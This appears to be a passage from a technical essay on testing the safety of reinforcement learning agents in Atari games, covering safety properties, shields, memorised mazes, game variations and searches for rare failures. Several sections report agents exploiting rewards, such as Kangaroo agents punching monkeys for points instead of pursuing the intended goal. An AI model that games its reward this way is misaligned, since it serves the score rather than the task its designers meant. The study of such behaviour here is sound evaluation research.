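There is good theoretical reason to expect training with sticky actions to make an agent more careful. In a deterministic game of Q\*bert, an agent that stops pressing the joystick one frame before landing at the edge is as safe as one that stops ten frames before. With sticky actions, a margin of m frames fails with probability ςᵐ, so narrow margins lose points, and training should push the agent towards wider ones.

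The agent widens its margin only as long as doing so raises its average score. Widening the margin from m to m + 1 frames reduces the chance of failure by ςᵐ(1 − ς). Suppose that ς is 0.25, losing a life takes away 1,000 points, and each extra frame of margin loses one point through slower play. Going from four frames to five then saves 2.9 points on average, more than the one point lost, but going from five to six saves only 0.7. The best margin is therefore five frames, with a failure probability of about 0.1% each time. If an episode contains 500 such moments, an agent that plays optimally for its average score will still fail at least once in 39% of episodes.

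It is unclear whether trained agents behave this way. Machado and colleagues do not report that any agent learned to switch early in Q\*bert. The recovery of Go-Explore's networks after training with sticky actions is equally consistent with wider margins and with narrow margins combined with better recovery after a late move. The robot's near misses in Pong suggest that an agent can train with plenty of noise and still leave almost no room for error. However, a second robot with slightly different timing introduces a constant shift, and nothing in training had rewarded the agent for guarding against one.

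None of these studies measured how close their agents came to a hazard. The most direct experiment would be to train one group of agents with sticky actions and another without, freeze both, and test each group under both conditions. Researchers could count lost lives as well as points, and read the positions of the player and the hazards from the console's memory to see how many frames each agent had to spare.

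## Checking every trace: safety properties in Atari games

Scores reveal failures only indirectly, so Giacobbe and colleagues tested trained Atari agents for specific failures. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. A safety property is a condition that must hold in every state of a trace, such as "the player does not lose a life". They ran each agent from 30 no-op starts, which give a deterministic agent only 30 traces, and checked every state in them. In about three-quarters of the tests, at least one of the 30 traces violated a safety property.

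### Deciding what counts as unsafe

In principle, a program could recognise unsafe states by reading the console's memory. Giacobbe and colleagues found the memory difficult to interpret correctly even for simple properties, so they used three other signals:

- The number of lives. The ALE keeps track of it in games that have lives, and the program labels a state unsafe if the number has just dropped.
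- The rewards. In Boxing, the agent loses a point for each hit it takes, and 100 hits knock it out. It can't lose points in any other way, so the program adds up the negative rewards and flags a knockout at −100.
- The pixels on the screen. In Assault, the player loses a life if the gun overheats, but also if an enemy laser hits. The lives counter can't distinguish the two, so the program checks the colours of particular pixels. These labels took the most work and are the most prone to mistakes.

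Giacobbe and colleagues also picked out two groups of properties that they expected most agents to satisfy. A property is "shallow" if the agent could always have avoided a violation by acting differently within the last ten frames, or a sixth of a second. Never overheating the gun in Assault is a shallow property, because the agent can stop firing as late as the last frame before the gun overheats.

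A property is "minimal" if an agent has to satisfy it to reach even 10% of the human reference score. In Bowling, one such property is to avoid missing all the pins. Minimal properties can still require foresight, since a badly aimed ball passes the pins hundreds of frames after the agent throws it.

The examples below come from *bounded-prescience*, the code that Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues published with the study.

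| Game | Unsafe event | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | The gun overheats and the player loses a life | Shallow |
| Double Dunk | The player steps out of bounds | Shallow |
| Gravitar | The ship runs out of fuel | Shallow |
| Bowling | The ball misses all the pins | Minimal |
| Boxing | The opponent knocks the agent out | Minimal |
| Bowling | The ball leaves at least one pin standing | Neither |
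| Freeway | A car hits the chicken | Neither |
| Breakout | The player loses a life | Neither |

### Results from about 9,000 traces

To choose the agents, Giacobbe and colleagues compared 29 algorithms by the number of games in which each had a top-five score. They kept the best ones that already had published trained agents, which were Ape-X, A3C, IQN and Rainbow, and added DQN for comparison. They used two separate implementations of DQN, and seven sets of trained agents in total.

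Testing seven sets of agents on 43 properties takes 301 analyses. In each one, the agent played for up to five minutes from each of the 30 starts, and it satisfied the property only if all 30 traces were safe. That makes 9,030 traces of up to 18,000 frames each, or at most about 163 million frames. Training a single agent on one game usually takes more frames than this, so the computation required is not a good reason to skip such a check.

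The agents satisfied the property in 72 of the 301 analyses, or 24%. The results by property were:

- All seven sets of agents violated 24 of the properties, including the one about the gun in Assault.
- All seven satisfied four of the properties.
- They differed on the other 15, which they satisfied in 44 of 105 analyses.

The four properties that all the agents satisfied are very easy to satisfy. In their published extended abstract, which covers 42 properties and six sets of agents, Giacobbe and colleagues call all four minimal, meaning that even random play satisfies each one more than half the time.

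IQN had the most safe traces, followed by A3C and Ape-X, but no algorithm reached 50% on the study's overall safety score. Agents with higher rewards tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69. If each data point is one of the seven sets of agents, the 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.95, so there could be no relationship or a very strong one. Even if the true correlation is 0.69, reward would explain only about half of the variation in safety.

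The two DQN implementations also differed noticeably in safety. Giacobbe and colleagues take this as evidence that safety depends on poorly understood details of training. Their DQN results therefore apply to the particular networks they tested, and another group's DQN could be more or less safe.

### Rare violations or constant ones?

Most analyses found either 30 safe traces out of 30 or none. This is hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time and that the remaining violations are relatively rare. If agents usually satisfied a property and occasionally violated it, a typical analysis would find 27 or 28 safe traces.

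Even the better agents often had no safe traces for a property. DQN had none for at least 26 of the 43 properties, and IQN, the safest algorithm, had none for at least 21.

The conclusion makes more sense as a description of individual moments. Giacobbe and colleagues mention elsewhere that unsafe states are relatively rare and that agents can avoid them from most positions. Suppose an agent causes a violation at one decision in a thousand. With 4,500 decisions in five minutes, the chance of a safe trace is

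0.999⁴⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1.1%

So an agent can behave safely at 99.9% of its decisions and still fail in almost every trace. A reader who saw only the per-decision rate would probably trust the agent for a whole game much more than one who saw only the per-trace rate.

The study found evidence of two problems. One is inconsistency, where an agent satisfies a property from some starts and violates it from others. Looking at individual traces, Giacobbe and colleagues found that agents often handled complicated and risky situations well but sometimes failed in simple ones, a kind of failure that an average score easily hides.

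The other problem, which was more common in these results, is consistent failure. When an agent overheats its gun in every trace, there are no good episodes to mask the bad ones. Looking at the worst scores would still not reveal the failure, because the highest-scoring trace contains it too. The evaluator will notice it only by deciding in advance to look for it.

Giacobbe and colleagues attribute consistent failures to the design of the rewards, which encourage progress through the game but leave out much of what makes play safe. This explanation fits Assault well, because an agent that overheats loses only the points it could have earned with the lost life, and it may earn enough by firing constantly to make up for them.

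The explanation fits other properties less well. In Bowling, knocking down all the pins at once earns a lot of points, so an agent that doesn't do it on every throw is missing points it could have scored. The 24 properties that every agent violated probably include both failures that barely lowered the agents' scores and feats beyond their skill. Preventing the first kind of violation would require changing the reward or adding a separate safety rule, while preventing the second would require better agents.

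The agents may also be less consistent than the results suggest. In Freeway, initial no-ops change nothing, so all 30 traces are identical and the result has to be 0 or 30. The same thing happens in any game where the agent's play soon converges to one sequence. Giacobbe and colleagues conclude from the extreme results that the properties are insensitive to noise, but in some games the no-ops may have added hardly any noise. Counting the distinct traces in each game would show how often this happened.

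### How far the results extend

Giacobbe and colleagues call their choice of properties "highly subjective", and the headline counts depend on it. A property that requires throwing only strikes counts the same as one that requires not letting a gun overheat. The difficulty classes are also debatable. The study's poster classes not losing in Fishing Derby as a minimal property, while the code gives that property no class. The code includes a mode for testing people on the same properties, and testing skilled players would be a good way to find out which ones are reasonable to expect.

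Cutting the episodes to five minutes mostly makes the agents look safer than they are. A life lost in the first five minutes is still lost if the game goes on, but an agent with no violations after five minutes could fail later. For example, an agent with an independent 10% chance of violating a property in each five-minute period would get through half an hour without a violation only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The 72 successes are therefore more doubtful than the 229 failures.

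The results are exact, but they also hold only for the 30 no-op starts. An agent that never hits a car in 30 undisturbed traces might hit one if sticky actions delayed a move by a frame or two. The failures are more informative than the passes, because they occurred under very mild conditions and many of the agents had probably trained from the same starts.

The 30 traces cover everything only if the agent is also deterministic. A3C normally is not, because it learns a probability for each action and samples its moves from those probabilities. Giacobbe and colleagues treat every policy as a fixed rule that maps states to actions, and they note that the final layer of each network ranks all the actions. This implies that their A3C agents always took the most probable action, although they do not describe how they made the policy deterministic.

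The conversion could change the results in either direction. Suppose an A3C agent playing Assault gives "fire" a probability of 60% and "wait" 40% at every step. Waiting that often may be enough to keep the gun cool, but the deterministic version fires at every step and overheats it. In other games, removing the random moves would prevent accidents. A3C's second place for safety therefore applies only to the modified agent. To estimate the original agent's failure probability, an evaluator has to run it repeatedly with its random choices intact.

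### A shield that looks a few steps ahead

Giacobbe and colleagues also tried to prevent the violations without retraining the agents. They used a shield, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces it if it is dangerous. Their version, the bounded-prescience shield, uses the emulator's ability to save and restore its state:

1. The shield saves the current state and tries out the agent's preferred action.
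2. It searches for a way to continue that keeps every state safe for the next H steps.
3. If it finds one, it restores the saved state and lets the agent take the action.
4. Otherwise it tries the agent's next choice, and so on down the ranking.
5. If no action has a safe continuation, the agent takes its original choice.

In Freeway, for instance, if moving up would put the chicken in front of a car, the shield blocks "up" and the agent takes its next-preferred action.

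With the shield at H = 5, DQN and IQN satisfied all the shallow properties, as did the other four sets of agents in the version with six. The shield also fixed failures on some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied from most starts. These inconsistent failures apparently needed only a small, well-timed correction.

Most of the consistent failures remained with the shield. DQN still had no safe traces for 26 properties, and IQN still had none for 21. In the extended abstract, all six sets of agents violated 23 of the 34 properties that were neither shallow nor minimal, and they all still violated 22 with the shield.

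Looking further ahead would help, but the number of paths to search grows exponentially, up to nᴴ for n available actions. Eighteen actions give about 1.9 million paths for five steps and 3.6 trillion for ten. The shield saves a lot of time by searching for alternatives only when the agent's own plan leads to a violation. It also stores unsafe paths from one step to the next. These shortcuts keep computation low when H is small, but avoiding a missed throw in Bowling would mean looking hundreds of frames ahead.

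The shield also relies on a deterministic emulator. With sticky actions, it would have to consider every possible delay. It could instead copy the state of the random number generator and predict which actions the emulator would repeat, but then the agent would be using information that no player has.

Shielded agents earned only marginally more reward on average than unshielded ones. Giacobbe and colleagues offer this as a reason why training does not eliminate the violations, since an agent that learned to avoid them would gain very little. The argument is convincing for shallow properties, because the shield prevented those violations and the score hardly changed. It is much weaker for properties whose violations the shield failed to prevent. An agent that never lost a life might score far more, but the experiment could not test this because the shielded agents still lost lives.

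### Shields that learn to predict the game

Later researchers replaced the emulator with a learned world model. This lets the shield operate during training and look further ahead, but the model's predictions can be wrong. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) used the safety labels from Giacobbe and colleagues with the DreamerV2 agent. When the agent proposes an action, the world model simulates 512 ways the game could continue over the next 15 steps. Extra networks estimate the risk beyond that, up to 30 steps or two seconds ahead. If at least 99% of the simulated continuations appear safe, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over.

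They trained one agent with the shield and one without in each of two games. In Assault, the shield reduced violations during training by 27%, and the best episode score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. In Seaquest, where the player's submarine rescues divers and fends off sharks, the shield reduced violations by 69%, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method to DreamerV3 and five games, with a stickiness of 0.25. The table gives the best episode score and the total number of violations over 10 million training steps.

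| Game | DreamerV3: best score | Violations | With shield: best score | Violations | IQN: best score | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 14,738 | 18,745 | 44,467 | 12,638 | 9,959 | 24,462 |
| Double Dunk | 24 | 877,499 | 24 | 66,248 | 24 | 188,363 |
| Enduro | 2,369 | 167,933 | 2,367 | 132,147 | 2,375 | 129,012 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 97,000 | 427,476 | 117,200 | 10,936 | 51,600 | 284,909 |
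| Seaquest | 4,860 | 73,641 | 145,550 | 40,147 | 34,150 | 53,516 |

A score can reveal little about safety. In Double Dunk, where the violations are stepping out of bounds and shooting before clearing the ball, all three agents reached the same best score, but DreamerV3 committed 13 times as many violations without a shield as with one. In Kung-Fu Master, the shield prevented 97% of the violations and the best score still went up. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case outside Atari. In a small grid world with slippery ground next to lava, an agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

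These totals include violations from early in training, when the agents had barely learned to play, so they do not give the failure probability of the finished agents. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the best episode is a poor guide to typical play. In Seaquest, the best score with the shield was 30 times the best score without it, but the two methods had almost equal average scores in a later comparison, which used five runs of each and slightly different safety rules.

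That comparison is part of *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), which has more informative Atari results than the 2023 studies. RECREG is a new shield with a less restrictive test. The 2023 shield simulates the agent taking the proposed action and then following its normal policy, whereas RECREG simulates the backup policy taking over straight after the action. RECREG therefore allows a risky-looking move as long as the backup policy could probably still keep the agent safe, much as Giacobbe and colleagues' shield allows any action that has a safe continuation.

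Goodall and Belardinelli tested six methods in Seaquest under two sets of rules, with a stickiness of 0.25:

- Under the basic rules, the submarine may surface only with a diver on board, and it must not run out of oxygen or let an enemy hit it.
- Under the deadline rule, it must return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

The table gives the average score and the number of violations per 10,000 steps. Three of the methods use a penalty or a constraint to build safety into the training objective instead of using a shield.

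| Method | Basic rules: score | Violations | Deadline: score | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no safety measures | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a penalty | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| DreamerV3 with the 2023 shield | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| DreamerV3 with RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |
| PPO with a penalty | 506 | 25.6 | 80 | 16.8 |
| CPO (constrained policy optimisation) | 543 | 23.9 | 342 | 22.0 |

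The results for DreamerV3 without safety measures support the idea that agents violate rules that their score doesn't penalize them for breaking. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that following the basic rules is close to ideal play, and the agent violated those rules fairly rarely. It was more than three times as likely to violate the rule that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which the game doesn't require.

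The benefit of shielding follows the same pattern. Under the deadline rule, both shields cut violations by more than 85% with no loss of score. The penalty reduced deadline violations as much as the shields did, but it also cut the agent's score by three-quarters. Under the basic rules, the shields cut violations by only about a fifth, which could easily be due to chance with five training runs per method. RECREG's higher scores could also be due to chance.

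None of these methods comes close to satisfying the properties in the strict sense that Giacobbe and colleagues used. At 15 decisions a second, 4.4 violations per 10,000 steps is about one every two and a half minutes, so an agent with that rate would fail in most five-minute traces.

Both learned shields come with mathematical guarantees, but the settings in these experiments make the guarantees very weak. The 2023 shield is designed to accept an action if the chance of a violation in the next 30 steps is at most 10%. Five minutes of play contain 150 such periods. If each had the full 10% risk, the chance of playing five minutes without a violation would be 0.9¹⁵⁰, or about one in seven million.

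RECREG's guarantee covers the whole episode only if the risks the shield permits at each step add up to no more than the total risk the designer will accept. In Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli allowed a risk of 1% at every step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps. The permitted risks add up to 270, so the guarantee does not cover the whole episode. They acknowledge that choosing the step limit freely gives up the formal guarantee. Keeping the total to 1% would require a limit of about one in 2.7 million per step, but with 512 imagined continuations, the smallest nonzero risk the shield can measure directly is one in 512.

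## Agents that pass noisy tests and fail when the game changes

The tests described so far all leave the game itself alone. An agent can do well in them with habits that work only in the version of the game it trained on. Researchers who look for such habits use tests that are easy to confuse with noisy ones, so it helps to separate three cases, here with Breakout as the example:

- A noisy test stays close to play the agent knows. Sticky actions make the paddle arrive a frame or two late, and the agent has to recover.
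- A test in an unfamiliar state keeps the rules but begins from a position the agent has never met, such as a wall with one brick missing from the middle.
- A test on a changed game alters the picture or the rules, for instance by painting the bricks another colour.

A failure probability applies only to the protocol it was measured under, so a bad result on a changed game doesn't directly measure how often the agent fails in the original. An agent that won every game of ordinary Pong but lost every game against an invisible opponent would still have a failure probability of zero in ordinary Pong. Another agent might lose one game in a hundred in both versions, which means it has a rare failure in the original game that the change doesn't affect.

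### Memorised mazes that survive the noise

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues showed that an agent can memorise its training levels and still score well on them when an evaluator disturbs its play. This is the main objection to relying on noisy tests.

Their test bed was small grid mazes, each with five objects. Two objects add a point each, two subtract a point each, and a key worth 0.1 ends the episode, so a perfect score is 2.1. An agent loses 0.01 for walking into a wall and a point if it has not taken the key after 200 steps. A seed number determines each maze, so they could generate as many as they wanted and keep some out of training.

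They trained A3C agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on unseen ones. In a second experiment, they made each object in each training maze good or bad at random, with equal odds, so an agent could learn the values only by memorizing them. The table gives average scores in the simplest mazes, which are empty rooms of 9 by 9 squares, for the three agents in each group that did best in training.

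| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Unseen mazes | Random rewards: training | Unseen mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, all four groups had perfect training scores, but their scores on unseen mazes ranged from below zero to perfect. The random rewards showed that the networks could memorise nearly everything about 1,000 mazes.

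Zhang and colleagues then tested agents trained without added noise on the mazes they had trained on, with a stickiness of 0.25, with random starting squares, and with both. Scores stayed high even for the agents that did badly on unseen mazes. Noise does expose the Brute, which fails as soon as it reaches a history it hasn't seen, but here it barely separated the agents that did well on unseen mazes from those that did badly.

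### Why the noise missed the problem

The traces suggest an explanation. In one, an agent trained on only 10 mazes tries to move right, but the sticky action carries it up a square instead. It moves back down and tries again. The agent has memorised what to do in each square, including those next to its usual route, and a repeated action rarely pushes it further than that. It had probably visited those neighbouring squares in training, because A3C samples its moves and so sometimes strays from the route even without sticky actions. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of memorisation a "soft" lookup table.

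A single noisy run can even make the worse agent look better. In the same maze, the agent trained on 10 mazes finished with about 2.07 points under sticky actions, while an agent trained on 10,000 mazes finished with about 1.09 after a repeated action happened to move it into a harmful object.

The study's main version of sticky actions repeats the agent's previous choice, which is milder than the ALE's rule of repeating the last executed action. Zhang and colleagues also tested the ALE's rule at many levels of stickiness. Very high levels drove scores below zero for agents trained on 10 mazes and for agents trained on 10,000, so the objection doesn't depend on the milder rule.

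Random starts did somewhat better, at least in individual traces. When the agent trained on 10 mazes began in a distant corner of a familiar maze with internal walls, it stayed trapped there for all 200 steps and collected nothing. Its penalties before the time limit came to 1.34 points, which means it walked into a wall 134 times. Zhang and colleagues chose this example by hand, but they conclude that random starts were the better of the two tests in their mazes. But random starts did not expose the agents that had memorised 1,000 mazes with random rewards, because those agents had learned to find their way around from any square and had memorised only which objects to collect.

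For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing agents on held-out levels even when the environment is already noisy. These levels come from the same generator as the training levels but are not used in training. Adding noise to a training level tests whether the agent can get back to a route it knows. The agent knows no route through a held-out level, so it needs a method that works on mazes in general.

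I would expect sticky actions to be more revealing in Atari than in these mazes.

Only the agent moves in the mazes, and it can usually undo a wrong step with one more step, whereas a late move in Q\*bert can lose a life. The mazes are tiny, and all the agents used one training method. The study shows that noisy tests can miss memorisation, but not how often they miss it in Atari. Its low scores are averages over new mazes, which the researchers drew at random and did not pick for difficulty. The agent that failed elsewhere was reliable on its own 10 mazes.

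### One filled segment in Amidar

Most Atari games have no level generator, so a researcher who wants new situations has to edit the game. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) did this with Amidar in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid, avoids five enemies and earns points the first time they cover each line segment. The researchers wrote a close copy of the game in which they could set the position of everything on the board.

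They divide the valid states of a game into three sets:

- S_on contains the states the agent meets when it follows its own policy from the usual start.
- S_off = S_reachable \ S_on contains the states that some other policy could reach from that start.
- S_unreachable = S \ S_reachable contains the states that obey the rules but that no policy can reach from that start.

Sticky actions, no-op starts and human starts all produce states from the first two sets. Witty and colleagues argue that only tests on the third set give clear evidence of generalisation. With enough exploration, an agent with a plain table of values could visit every reachable state and learn the best action in each. It would pass any test on reachable states, but few people would say it had generalised. Evaluators also rarely know which reachable states the agent saw in training.

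The researchers trained their agent, a DQN with several later improvements, from one fixed start in a deterministic game. In their opening example, they filled in one line segment before play began. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of the usual amount. Across all the tests, the agent did worst when the researchers filled in one to four segments or moved the player's starting position. It mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had covered one segment.

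Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each kind of change to check whether these boards were playable. The agents trained with filled segments and with moved starts earned 77% and 90% of the original agent's normal reward, so the boards themselves can't explain the collapse. But an agent trained on boards with one to four enemies removed earned only 14% of the normal reward, which makes a low score on those boards hard to interpret.

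In the normal game, the errors in the agent's value estimates were small and split about equally between overestimates and underestimates. In unfamiliar states, the agent always overestimated the reward it would collect, so an evaluator could not have used a low estimate to tell that the agent was in a state it couldn't handle.

An agent given more varied training, with 50 random actions at the start of each episode, scored almost twice as much as the original agent from human starts and on all the edited boards. According to *Explore-Go* (2024), practice in reachable states could carry over to unreachable ones because an agent that has to handle more states can rely less on coincidences that hold only along its usual route. The Amidar results are therefore a warning about agents trained from a single fixed start, and an agent trained with sticky actions might well do better.

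### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Noise in training does not remove every coincidence. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found this problem in Pong while building agents whose decisions people can read. These agents turn the screen into a list of objects, compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree.

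One tree for Pong selected actions based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay, and the correlation between the heights of that paddle and the ball is above 99%. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle therefore also lines up with the ball. Because the ball flickers on screen, the paddle's position may even be more reliable than the ball's.

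Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but left its play unchanged. The readable agents and ordinary PPO agents dropped to the level of random play, and DQN agents fell similarly. The task was still possible, since new agents trained with the opponent removed from the list of objects could play both versions.

Importance maps, a common tool for inspecting networks, had not revealed this. They highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a decision, and here they marked the ball and both paddles, so an inspector would have concluded that the agent was watching the right things.

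Sticky actions can't expose this shortcut either. The agents had already trained with them on the v5 version of the game. A repeated action delays the agent's paddle, but the opponent's paddle still follows the ball, so the shortcut is just as useful. Running more noisy episodes would only give a more precise measure of how well the shortcut works.

Following the opponent's paddle works very well in ordinary Pong. It would cause a failure only when the paddle's position no longer matched the ball's, and the study did not count such moments.

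### Simpler games and lower scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* extends this kind of test to 33 Atari games by introducing HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations of them. Each variation overwrites bytes in the console's memory while the game runs. In HackAtari's version of the Pong test, the opponent stays visible but stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent.

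The researchers mostly chose variations that make the game easier or should make no difference, because a low score on a harder game might reflect only the difficulty. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with a stickiness of 0.25, and the researchers tested them with the same stickiness and up to 30 no-ops. To check whether the variations were easier, they also analysed the play of 128 people. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15.

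The table shows scores before and after some of the changes.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
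| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |

To compare games, the researchers subtract the score of random play (R) from each score (M) and compute the relative change:

change = [(M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)] / |M_old − R_old|

Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO's lead over random play shrinks by 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6. IMPALA's lead shrinks by 10%, so not every agent depends on the opponent's paddle.

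IMPALA was the most robust of the agents that learn from pixels, but the game variations still cut its performance by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

These are changes in typical performance. Each agent's figure is an interquartile mean over its episodes, so it would not reveal a rare failure in either version of a game.

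### What the falls have in common, and what they don't

The drops in score probably have more than one cause. Recolouring a boxer does not change what each punch is worth, so PPO's drop from 99 to −1 must come from how the network responds to the picture. In Kangaroo, the stated goal is to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, and agents learn to do that. Removing the monkeys also removes those points. The agent had learned what the reward favoured, so the fault lies at least partly in the reward. The same may be true of Seaquest without enemies to shoot.

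Agents with similar scores can also have different weaknesses. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms and measured how much each object on the screen contributed to the network's decisions. PPO, A2C and QR-DQN (a variant of DQN that learns a distribution of returns) all reached about 400 points. The bricks accounted for about 60% of the measured influence in QR-DQN and DQN, but about 20% in PPO and A2C.

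Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their points at some stages of training, while PPO and A2C lost almost none. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which had little influence on any of the networks, had no measurable effect. Here the measurements predicted which agents would fail. People had drawn the wrong conclusions about Pong from similar maps, but Beylier and colleagues compared algorithms and then tested the prediction by changing the game.

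The HackAtari results agree about PPO, which scored 391 with normal bricks and 413 with red ones, but disagree about DQN, which went from 123 to 144. The two studies used different trained networks and may have used different colours. Atari agents usually receive a greyscale picture, so a new colour affects them only by changing the brightness. One recoloured game is therefore weak evidence that an agent will cope with others. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks more thoroughly, testing agents on all 25 combinations of five paddle colours and five brick colours.

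Giving the agent a list or map of objects instead of the raw picture helps with some changes. The score of a PPO agent that received object masks fell from 94 to 80 in Boxing when the player was red, and from 18 to 12 in Pong when the opponent didn't move. But the same kind of agent scored 0 in Freeway when the cars were stopped. The readable agents with decision trees had the smallest overall drop in performance in the HackAtari study, about 20%.

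### How fair is the comparison with people?

The human results support the claim that most of the variations are easier, but they are weaker evidence that people adapt better than the agents. Everyone played the original game first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' networks were frozen. A fairer test of adaptation would let the agents train briefly on the variation, or count only each person's first game of it.

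The percentages also obscure large differences in skill. In Pong, people's lead over random play grew by 55%, but they lost by about 12 points on average, while IMPALA won by 6. In Breakout, IMPALA's score with a red paddle and ball was a quarter of its normal score but still seven times the human average. Some of the human averages are also imprecise, because only eight or nine people played each game.

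None of this explains why PPO can barely cross a road when the cars have stopped. The narrower conclusion, that high scores under sticky actions can depend on details a person would ignore, holds up well without the human comparison.

The HackAtari paper lists three limitations. Atari's simple graphics may not represent more realistic tasks. The variations have no common scale of difficulty, so it is hard to interpret the size of a drop in performance. If the collection becomes popular, developers may tune agents to its particular changes, which would make it a less useful test. The researchers think that an agent trained only on the original game has probably learned the intended task if it can handle enough variations.

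Keeping some variations secret or creating new ones for each test would reduce the risk of tuning. *JAXtari* (2026) makes new variations easier to create by rebuilding the games' logic from scratch, so researchers can edit objects and rules directly instead of finding the right byte of memory.

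## Searching for rare failures instead of waiting for them

Tests on changed games find faults that tests with added noise miss, but they don't measure how often an agent fails in the game it trained on. When those failures are rare, an evaluator who picks test episodes at random can wait a very long time to see one. Search methods concentrate testing on the episodes where the agent is most likely to fail.

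### What it costs to wait

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how long it takes for a failure to appear on two simulated control tasks. In one, the agent moves the joints of a humanoid body to keep it standing from a random starting pose, and a fall counts as a catastrophic failure. In the other, the agent drives a car around a random track, and hitting a wall counts as a catastrophic failure. Neither task is an Atari game, so the results can't be used to estimate how often DQN or Rainbow fails.

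The researchers evaluated five agents on each task. The median humanoid agent trained for just under 300,000 episodes and then fell about once in 110,000 test episodes. By the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, an evaluator needs about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent trained on. Most evaluations are far shorter. An evaluator who stopped after 10,000 episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no falls, and would then probably conclude that the agent doesn't fall.

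### Learning from weaker agents where to look

An obvious alternative is to adjust the starting pose step by step until the agent falls. But the only signal is whether it fell, and for a good agent the answer is nearly always no, so the search has nothing to climb. Uesato and colleagues got around this by learning from earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often:

1. During training, they record the starting condition of each episode, how far training has progressed, how much random exploration the agent is using, and whether it fails.
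2. They train a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure from any starting condition.
3. To test the final agent, they draw a large batch of starting conditions from the usual distribution (1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses) and run only the predictor on them, which costs almost nothing.
4. They run the agent from the one start with the highest predicted risk.
5. If it survives, they draw a new batch and try again.

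The table gives the median number of episodes before the first failure, with the average time that took.

| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Median gain in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes (2.7 hours) | 5 episodes (1.1 minutes) | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes (77 hours) | 33 episodes (6 minutes) | 3,100 times |

The last column is the median of five separate gains, so it differs a little from the ratio of the other two. Training the predictor took about 5 minutes for driving and 70 for the humanoid. Including that time, the search was still 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

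The method assumes that early and late versions of an agent fail in similar ways. They don't have to fail equally often. Suppose the risk is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

where g is how dangerous the start x is and h is how weak the agent θ is. The search only needs to rank the starts, so a predictor that gets h wrong by a factor of a hundred still picks the same ones. If the final agent has developed a new kind of failure that its earlier versions never showed, though, the predictor directs the search to the wrong places. The assumption held well enough in these two tasks. Whether it holds for an agent whose strategy changes completely during training is much less clear.

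Uesato and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation: rerunning the agent from the starts where it had failed during training. For the median humanoid agent, this took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall, far fewer than random testing but far more than the predictor. It found no falls for one of the five humanoid agents, which had apparently learned to handle the poses that once made it fall, though other poses still did.

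### Getting an unbiased failure probability from a biased test

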